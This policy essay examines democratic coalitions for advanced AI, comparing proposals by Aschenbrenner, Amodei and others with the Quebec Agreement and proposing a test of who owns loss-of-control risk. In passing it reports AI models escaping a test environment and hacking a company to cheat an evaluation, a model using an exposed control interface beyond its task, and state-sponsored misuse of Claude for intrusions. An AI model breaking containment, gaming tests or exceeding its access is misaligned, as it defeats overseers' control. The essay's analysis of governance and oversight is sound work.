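# Democratic coalitions against rival states in AI, and who in them is responsible for loss of control

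## Background: two kinds of AI danger and the wartime model for sharing a weapon

Some researchers, technology executives and policy analysts have proposed that the United States and its democratic allies develop or control the most advanced artificial intelligence together, so that authoritarian governments, above all China's, do not take the lead. Some advocates want a government-run project that Washington shares with a few close allies. Others would leave development to private companies and deny rivals the chips they need. Still others propose a defence alliance built around testing AI systems for threats, or a jointly owned laboratory in which allied governments hold votes. Most are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly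 every field. They expect the states that control such systems to gain a large military and economic advantage, and they want those states to be democracies. Critics argue that any workable arrangement must include China.

Two different dangers lie behind this debate, and a coalition that suits one of them may do little about the other.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people or governments cause by directing an AI system to do it. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct or stop. This distinction is standard. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report, a large expert panel's assessment, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It classes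 possible loss of control as a malfunction. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a digest for security professionals, defines loss of control as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, and describes it as still hypothetical. Researchers have begun to treat loss of control as a separate subject, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from the general evaluation of AI systems.

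A 2025 espionage campaign illustrates misuse by a rival state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude, the American company's AI model, to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group intended these intrusions, and Claude helped carry them out.

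Such cases have continued. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Russia-linked group used Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The group relied on AI at nearly every stage, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company disrupted every operation described in the report, and that none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos-class, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). This is some evidence that a developer can keep hostile users away from its best systems, though the attackers may not have needed them.

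An incident at an American laboratory illustrates the other danger. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on an evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged a "significant security incident" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The models acted autonomously, and no spy or hostile government directed them. Although they acted against OpenAI's intentions, the episode falls short of loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI could still investigate what had happened and tighten the restrictions on its systems.

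The difference matters for designing institutions. A coalition can exclude a rival state by refusing it chips and closing its accounts, outpace it by developing faster, or deter it by threatening retaliation. All of these approaches require an adversary outside the coalition, whose interests it can threaten and whose supplies it can cut off. OpenAI's models were already inside a leading company in the leading country, and a longer American lead over China would not by itself have prevented the break-in. If a coalition stays ahead, its own laboratories will hold the world's most capable systems, and therefore some of the hardest to contain. Advocates of a lead answer that it gives the coalition time to make those systems safe before a rival catches up, but this needs evidence that governments and companies would use the time that way.

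One danger can also lead to the other. A government that steals a model may then lose control of it, and a company racing against a rival may skimp on containment. But the two dangers still require different remedies, and power over chips or foreign users does not give an institution power over a training run at home.

### The Quebec Agreement

The secret wartime pact between the United States and Britain on the atomic bomb is the best-known precedent for sharing a decisive technology within an alliance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses it as the model for an AGI project shared among close allies, though critics doubt that nuclear analogies apply to software.

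Britain had started ahead of the United States. In July 1941 a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible before the end of the war, and its findings helped persuade President Franklin D. Roosevelt to expand the American effort. Roosevelt offered a joint project that autumn, but the British did not take up the offer. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, and the minister in charge of the British work warned Prime Minister Winston Churchill that its value as a bargaining asset was shrinking. American officials now saw little reason to share. They withheld information on plutonium and bomb design, the British stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then cut off exchange altogether. British planners estimated that a bomb programme of their own would need some 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel and would probably come too late to affect the war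 in Europe, so Churchill negotiated as the weaker party.

Churchill and Roosevelt approved the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Its five articles refer to the bomb project by its British cover name, Tube Alloys. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without each other's consent. In the fourth article, Britain accepted that the American president would set the terms on which it shared in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States carried the heavy burden of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest in those advantages beyond what the president considered fair and just. This left the decision about British civil nuclear power to the United States, but did not ban it.

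The fifth article created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada did not sign the agreement. The committee, subject to the control of the governments, was to agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep all sections of the project under constant review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle questions of interpretation. The article does not list accidents, radiation or plant safety among the committee's functions.

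The article also set three levels of information exchange. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything. Scientists in the two countries would exchange information fully if they worked on the same section of the research. The governments would exchange information on the design and operation of large plants under ad hoc arrangements that the committee had to approve.

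The committee met only eight times in the next two years, and Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, learned only on the morning of the first meeting that he was its chairman. The consent clause was used on 4 July 1945, when the senior British military representative in Washington agreed that the committee would record the use of the bomb against Japan as its own decision. A Soviet agent reported details of the agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, about two weeks after the signing, but the United States Congress did not learn of it until May 1947. The British public learned of it in 1954, the year of the command paper listed in UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*.

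### How the partnership broke down

Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan until both sides ended it. The American copy of the agreement then went missing in Roosevelt's papers. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes what followed. The wartime pact's only purpose had been to finish the bomb as early as possible, and that purpose ended with the war. Britain wanted an atomic programme at home, the United Nations was about to discuss international control, and Congress was preparing legislation.

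In November 1945, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, and American officials balked at helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also objected that the United Nations Charter would require them to register, and so reveal, any new agreement. When talks broke down in April 1946, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested that Britain had given up its own work during the war and had earned the information. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, where they gained. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" had covered only basic scientific information, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

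That summer, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), usually called the McMahon Act, prohibited the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", covering the manufacture of weapons and the production of fissionable material, with penalties up to death for disclosures intended to injure the United States. An international arrangement could override the Act only if it was a treaty that the Senate had approved or an agreement that Congress approved after the Act. The Quebec pact, which two leaders had made in secret, was neither. Congress removed much of the pact's substance by ordinary law without knowing that the pact existed.

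In January 1947 a British cabinet committee decided to build a bomb independently. The reasons included the American withdrawal, fear of a return to American isolationism, and concern for Britain's standing as a great power.

Washington resumed negotiations because it needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. At a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in December 1947, according to minutes in the U.S. State Department files, the American side admitted that the 1946 Act had held up cooperation but saw considerable areas in which both sides could benefit. The two sides reached an informal arrangement, or modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948. Two weeks later, Under Secretary of State Lovett listed what the United States had obtained in a draft statement for Congress's atomic energy committee,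 *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948). The consent clause had been dropped, America would receive all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, and Britain would run down most of its stockpile of about 3,200 tons. On the exchange of information, he wrote that "we stand to learn more than we give."

The Combined Policy Committee survived with reduced powers. Arneson recorded that it could still allocate raw materials, supervise the joint purchasing agency and consider general questions of cooperation, but it no longer agreed a common programme of work. The member countries continued to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. In July 1948 American members of the committee discussed a report that a British plutonium programme seemed to be heading towards weapons, according to later U.S. State Department minutes. Britain tested its first bomb in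 October 1952. The Soviet Union, the main target of the secrecy, had already tested one in 1949. In 1954 the U.S. Congress kept the ban on exchanging restricted data but allowed authorised exceptions, and in 1958 a new defence agreement restored close nuclear cooperation with Britain.

The wartime pact met its own aims: the partners built the bomb less than two years after signing and respected the consent clause. But it gave a junior partner little to rely on afterwards. Britain's influence depended on contributing something the Americans could not easily replace, first scientists and later uranium, and its veto lasted only until Congress found out about it. An ally offered a similar place in an AGI project would have reason to ask which legislature had ratified the offer, and what bargaining power it would still have once the system worked.

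### A model for the outer tier

The Quebec pact is a model for an inner tier, the few allies who share the technology itself. Coalition proposals model the outer tier, a wider group of states that receive benefits in return for accepting limits, on the civil nuclear arrangements of the following decades. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissionable material to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) included sections on cooperation with other nations and an international atomic pool, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections.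 In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The inspectors look for material that a government has diverted to weapons, which is a form of misuse. The agency also publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators license the plants and shut them down.

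### Who owns the problem: a four-part test

Both precedents deal mainly with who may have a technology and what they may do with it. To find out whether a coalition has also provided for loss of control, one can ask four questions about it:

1. Does a named body have loss of control in its mandate?
2. Does that body have its own staff, money and computing power?
3. Does it see the systems while developers are still building them?
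4. Can it delay or stop the work?

A body that meets all four conditions has institutional ownership of the problem. The second condition includes computing power because examiners have to run a large model many times to learn how it behaves, and if they borrow the developer's machines, they can test only as much as the developer permits. The third specifies timing because a system can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The fourth requires that an outside body have the power to make a developer stop, which a voluntary pause, though valuable, does not provide. OpenAI, for example, made its own decision to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after a breach in which an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety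 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

On the same test, with accidents in place of loss of control, the Combined Policy Committee fails and the Atomic Energy Commission nearly passes. The Committee reviewed the whole bomb project and agreed its programme, so it had access and some power over the work, but nobody had given it the job of preventing accidents. The U.S. Congress set up the Commission in the same 1946 Act that cut off the British. The Commission could set standards to minimise danger from explosions, hire its own staff and build its own facilities. The Act directed it to inspect the production of fissionable material frequently, and required it to recall material from anyone who failed to observe its safety standards. The Commission falls short because it had a conflict of interest. It also owned the main production plants and was responsible for making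 the material, so it supervised itself in the most dangerous work.

To see how the test applies to AI, suppose five democracies set up an Allied AI Board to assess the risks of advanced systems, "including systems that evade human control". The board employs 60 examiners and has a secure budget, but it runs its tests on computers lent by the laboratories. Each laboratory gives the board a finished model one month before release. The board can publish its findings, advise ministers, and fine any company that sells restricted chips to a rival state.

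The board has the mandate. It has staff and money but no computing power, so it only partly satisfies the second question. It fails the third because a model could escape during a laboratory's internal tests, months before the examiners received it. It also fails the fourth, because its power to fine chip sellers affects a rival's access to hardware, and a minister can ignore its advice.

The board would meet all four criteria if the five governments bought it a computing cluster of its own, stationed examiners inside the laboratories with access to the records of training and internal testing, and let the director suspend any training run for 60 days unless the ministers jointly voted to overrule. But each suspension could shorten the coalition's lead over the rival by up to two months, and the ministers who could overrule the director founded the coalition to stay ahead.

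## A government-run AGI project shared among close allies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that superintelligence could arrive by 2030. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicted that the United States government would take charge of building it, the leading laboratories would merge into a single effort, and close allies would join. This was mainly a forecast, but he also defended the arrangement as the least bad option because he thought private companies could not protect such a system from foreign spies and should not command it.

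### From military power to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. He expected superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thought the leading country could even defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny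 drones and mass-producing interceptors.

This is the most speculative step. The coalition of 1991 had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a better interceptor designed by an AI system would still require factories, materials and tests. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build more factories too, though he concedes that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this down. He also thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up, because superhuman hacking could disable an enemy's forces without new factories.

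Aschenbrenner thought the United States might lose its lead. China could already make chips that he considered good enough, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. The American laboratories' main advantage was their algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power. But an expert could explain the key ideas in an hour's phone call, and a spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have the finished system. He argued that once Chinese intelligence made those weights its top target, no private company could protect them alone. Staff would need intensive vetting and constant monitoring, and would have to work in rooms built for classified material. The data centres would need physical protection that only a government can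 provide. He considered security alone a sufficient reason for a government project.

The remaining argument is about who should command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner compared leaving it to a chief executive with giving Elon Musk the final say over the nuclear arsenal. He argued that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories failed the first time they were tested. But in another context, he warned that perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would free a dictator from any fear of a coup. The same machines would let an American president bypass generals who refuse illegal orders, removing one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on.

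Aschenbrenner imagined the government working with companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the AI laboratories and the large cloud companies. He did not expect outright nationalisation. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would reserve the military uses for itself. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would sell civilian versions, much as Boeing had used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

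### The inner pact and the wider offer

The inner tier of allies would be a few democracies with an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement. They would pool their resources to develop superintelligence and accept the same terms for its use, including the consent clause. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other core democracies would contribute their industrial base. Aschenbrenner expected this alliance to coordinate closely on safety and to provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence.

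He does not explain how the allies would apply those checks. He gives them no votes, no inspectors and no right to refuse a training run, and he wants the huge new computing clusters to be in the United States. The consent clause would let Britain object to an AI-directed attack on a third country, but it would give allies nothing to veto if a model escaped during testing, because no government would have decided to use it.

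Some allies would still have a stronger position than wartime Britain. The project would need continued deliveries from chip suppliers in Japan or South Korea, and their governments could threaten to block them. This leverage would last until the United States could make the parts itself, perhaps with the project's help.

The outer tier is modeled on Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would offer a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a commitment not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about how they deploy AI, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses. China would get its offer once it was clear the United States would win decisively. China would receive benefits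 and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, and would accept nonproliferation and safety norms.

In this bargain, the countries with weaker systems would make the safety commitments. The coalition would have the strongest systems and promise restraint in using them, but it would accept no limit on how it develops them. The nuclear powers at least promised disarmament talks under the nuclear treaty. Aschenbrenner also wants the coalition to have tools for shutting down rogue superintelligences from other countries' careless projects, but he does not say who would shut down one from the coalition's own project.

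### A three-month delay

Aschenbrenner asks whether people can reliably control and trust billions of superintelligent agents, and he treats the problem as unsolved. He argues that commercial competition would push laboratories to race ahead without solving it, and that regulators would be too slow for a situation that changed every week. He dismisses a safety treaty with China as fanciful, because each side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. The remaining option, for him, is a government project with a lead large enough that it could slow down.

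If the rival keeps moving at the same pace, a coalition with a 24-month lead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead falls a month behind if it stops for three. Aschenbrenner suggests that the project might delay by six months at a critical point, or devote a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend.

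Aschenbrenner then describes the project deciding whether to delay its next training run by three months. Its alignment measurements look ambiguous, and there are signs that the next generation of superintelligence might go wrong. Meanwhile, intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not say what the project should do. He says such trade-offs need a serious chain of command, and admits he is not confident that a government project would handle them competently. In his example, the theft has wiped out the lead just when the project needs to use it, so a plan that relies on a lead for safety also needs a rule for what to do without one.

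On the four-part test, the project does well on access and poorly on most of the rest. Its staff would see every system from the start of training. Its director would have to prevent rogue superintelligence while also building AGI fast, putting the economy on a wartime footing and fending off Chinese attacks. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. No separate body would have loss of control as its main job. Alignment research might get a large share of the computing power, but nothing guarantees it. The chain of command could stop a training run, but Aschenbrenner does not say who would decide, on what evidence, or whether anyone could overrule a director who wanted to go on.

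Aschenbrenner proposes some outside checks. He thinks the government should not repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about. Congress would probably have to be involved, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. That would give senators a say in who runs the project, but not in whether a particular training run goes ahead. He acknowledges that almost nobody has worked out how the checks and balances would function.

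### The idea reaches Washington

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), sent to lawmakers on 19 November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of others in the defence supply system.

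The Commission's recommendation does not mention safety, loss of control or allies, although its recommendation on quantum technology in the same report allowed for work with key international partners. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the AGI project would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. When the interviewer asked about the danger that humans could lose control, Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one, which did not address whether either government could control the system. He added that there were risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues".

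The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, also supported the idea. Its January memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. The Commission's next proposals, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), included tracking technology for exported AI chips. The Commission put a recommendation on advanced technology competition with China in a classified annex.

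### Staff and money for controlling the systems

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI tried to work out how such a project would run. Gladstone is a small firm that the State Department hired in 2022 to report on AI risks, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The two spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and some passages are redacted, so outsiders cannot check many of the claims.

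The interviews support Aschenbrenner on espionage. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model, and said that both had gone unfixed for months. Harris and Harris add that American agencies are barred from spying on American companies but Chinese agencies are not, so Beijing may know more than Washington about an American laboratory's progress. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories.

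Harris and Harris also give loss of control its own section. One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to retrieve a piece of text from a software container, but a bug kept the container from starting. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to launch a new container that printed the text. A dozen current and former laboratory researchers disagree widely about the chance of losing control of superintelligence, typically putting it between 10% and 80%. Harris and Harris add that control cannot be separated from security, because an enemy who tampered with the training data could leave a hidden instruction in the finished system.

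Under the plan, at least one full-time expert would serve as an "ombudsman of AI control", a role that a former intelligence executive suggested. The ombudsman would report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over development and deployment. Teams working on control would get significant computing power and talent. Researchers would have legal protection if they contradicted their managers. If tests showed that a model had become dangerously persuasive, nobody would use it unsupervised.

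The government would have to pay for most of this. Large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. Harris and Harris doubt that Washington could fund the whole project. They would let private investors pay for making the models more capable and earn a return from selling those that are safe to sell. The government would fund security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to support. The Energy Department would probably supervise, and the laboratories would do much of the daily work.

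This goes well beyond Aschenbrenner on the test's second condition. But one ombudsman is a small check on the staff of several merged laboratories, and "significant" doesn't specify a number. The funding plan also gives investors a reason to want the next model ready for sale, which adds commercial pressure to the pressure from China.

### Who could stop a training run?

Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve any training run that could bring major new weapons capabilities. One would represent strategy, another security and another control. They also want the project to be able to halt if it suffers a serious security breach, if evidence suggests that people could not control a superintelligence under current conditions, or if oversight is about to fail. The United States should also have the option of not building superintelligence at all, in their view. But they do not say how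 many people must approve a decision, or what happens when the control representative objects and the others want to proceed, so it is unclear whether that representative could stop the work or only advise against it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, answers this question in much more detail. She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, and asks how to make one less dangerous if it does. She announces four priorities but names three: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to keep the option of abandoning the race, and to plan for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features:

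1. Regular and emergency reports on dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who dissent.
2. Procedures for pausing the work.
3. A board with binding authority.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises.
6. A project to develop ways of verifying international agreements.
7. Limits on the use of AI systems to speed up AI research.

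Suppose a junior engineer notices at two in the morning that a model in training is trying to break out of its environment. The engineer calls a designated senior colleague, who halts the run. This colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch learn of it a few hours later. The board then decides whether to resume, for which it needs to see a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, so longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

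Even without an alarm, a supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage: the start of training, the move from basic training to refinement, the first use inside the project, and any new access to data, computers or outside systems. Congress would give the board its powers by law. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise, and she suggests that the president nominate them and the Senate confirm them, much as they do the heads of American nuclear safety bodies. The president could order a halt at any time, but after a staff alarm the board would have the final say on restarting.

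This comes closest to institutional ownership among the American designs. The board has a mandate to judge technical safety, including loss of control, and it can stop the work. It would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and personnel. Its main weakness is that Hastings-Woodhouse gives it staff for audit and risk teams but no budget or computing power of its own, so it would have to rely on machines that the project controls. The board is also supposed to leave strategy to others, but she admits that strategy and technical safety can't be cleanly separated. A member who has just read an alarming intelligence report about China may accept a weaker safety case.

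She tries to limit that pressure by keeping the intelligence division separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their incautious pace on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. If the board ordered a long pause, she would have the United States tell China about it, ideally with evidence of the danger, and open treaty talks.

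Her rules would probably slow the project a lot. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely and the project should accept the delay. The Commission wanted a programme dedicated to racing. Congress would have to create that programme and, in the same period, give a board the power to delay it indefinitely.

Allies have almost no place in these later plans. Harris and Harris would share benefits with them and work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments, among others, to protect chip supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions foreign partners for verification research, but her board is entirely American. Her plan does include a procedure for stopping, which Aschenbrenner's plan lacks, although his includes the allies. If Britain joined a project like hers, it would share the consequences of an AI's escape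 but have no seat on the body meant to prevent one. Congress could give allies seats by law, though the fate of the wartime pact suggests that they should ask for a treaty.

### The forecast and December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected AI-driven research to accelerate sharply by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to follow by 2030. He thought frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system autonomously hacking critical systems, would help convince officials.

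Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though the target was an AI hosting company rather than a power grid. It did not lead to a government takeover, and in December 2026 private companies were still building the most advanced American models. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), an August briefing for lawmakers, discussed public shareholdings in the context of distributing the wealth that AI creates. A shareholding would not by itself merge the laboratories or put their work under military security.

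Commentators also disagreed about the wartime model. In September, Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. A month later, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument about command, but Ackerman was objecting to the companies' owners.

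The forecast could still come true, since its window runs to 2028. But Aschenbrenner wanted the government to step in a couple of years before the sharp acceleration, to leave time to secure the laboratories, brief officials and build a working merged organisation. On his dates, that means starting in 2026 or 2027. Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that construction of a fully secure data centre might have to begin within months. If the US government takes over late, its officials could face the decision about a three-month delay before they have agreed who is entitled to make it.

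## A coalition of democracies that keeps its lead by controlling chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants democracies to have the most powerful AI first, but he would leave private companies to build it. Governments would work together to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China and other adversaries. Amodei set out this plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, and called it an "entente strategy". He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute, which he said laid out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the name to Amodei and RAND in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, his attack on the idea.

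### From a temporary advantage to a buffer

In 2024 Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. He thought AI could help either side in a conflict and would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, two of an autocrat's main tools. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies.

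The coalition would secure its supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting clear advantage, perhaps only temporary, to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, which he called the carrot and compared to Atoms for Peace. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. This first version of the entente deals with what governments might do to each other and to their own citizens, and has no provision for AI systems that escape control.

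Amodei dealt with both dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He listed five kinds of risk, starting with "autonomy risks", his term for AI systems acting against people's intentions. He also ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

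He admitted that his two main aims conflict, because a democracy that takes time to make its AI safe gives autocracies time to catch up. He did not think a general halt was possible, because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce an agreement. His solution was for democracies to slow China by refusing to sell it chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. This would give them a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among their own companies.

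Aschenbrenner had also wanted a lead big enough to allow a delay. He would protect it mainly by tightening security at American laboratories, whereas Amodei would get most of it by denying chips to Chinese ones. In both plans, someone inside the coalition still has to decide to use the time for safety.

### How chip controls work

AI companies need advanced chips to run experiments, train models, and serve them to customers. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that an advantage in chips compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It can then train a better model and use that model to help develop the next one.

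A few democracies dominate this supply chain. Nvidia and AMD design leading chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and Samsung in South Korea makes both chips and memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. China cannot buy those machines, and it has trouble mass-producing the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic expects Chinese chipmakers to remain far behind, especially if allied governments also restrict the sale and servicing of older printing machines.

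No single government controls the whole chip supply chain, so the strategy needs a coalition. If the United States stopped its toolmakers from selling to China but Japan did not restrict its own, Chinese factories could buy some of what they needed from Japanese firms. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* recommends close cooperation with Japan on advanced AI, partly because of the country's place in the supply chain. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains, though its members have not adopted Amodei's whole programme.

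The controls are also meant to attract new members. A country with no chip industry that wanted to build a large data centre could join the coalition and freely buy the best chips. It would also get help with defence and quicker access to new medicines. In return, it would have to apply the coalition's export controls and meet its other standards. If it stayed out, it would have to rely on Chinese chips, which are scarcer and less powerful. Each new member enlarges the coalition's market and leaves fewer places where a rival can buy or rent computing power.

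The existing controls leak. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Anthropic also cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese laboratories have also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic wanted more money for enforcement, an end to Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a law making such distillation clearly illegal.

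Critics of export controls worry that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic replied that Beijing had begun its main industrial programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. China therefore already wanted independence, but the controls may still have strengthened its determination. Statements by Chinese executives are better evidence for Anthropic's side. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

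### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it said such estimates were uncertain. It thought the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead in capabilities of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, so the range is best read as a goal. Its main supporting figure is a projection that, with tighter controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The projection comes from "one study" that the text does not name. It assumes the controls work, and it does not translate directly into months of lead.

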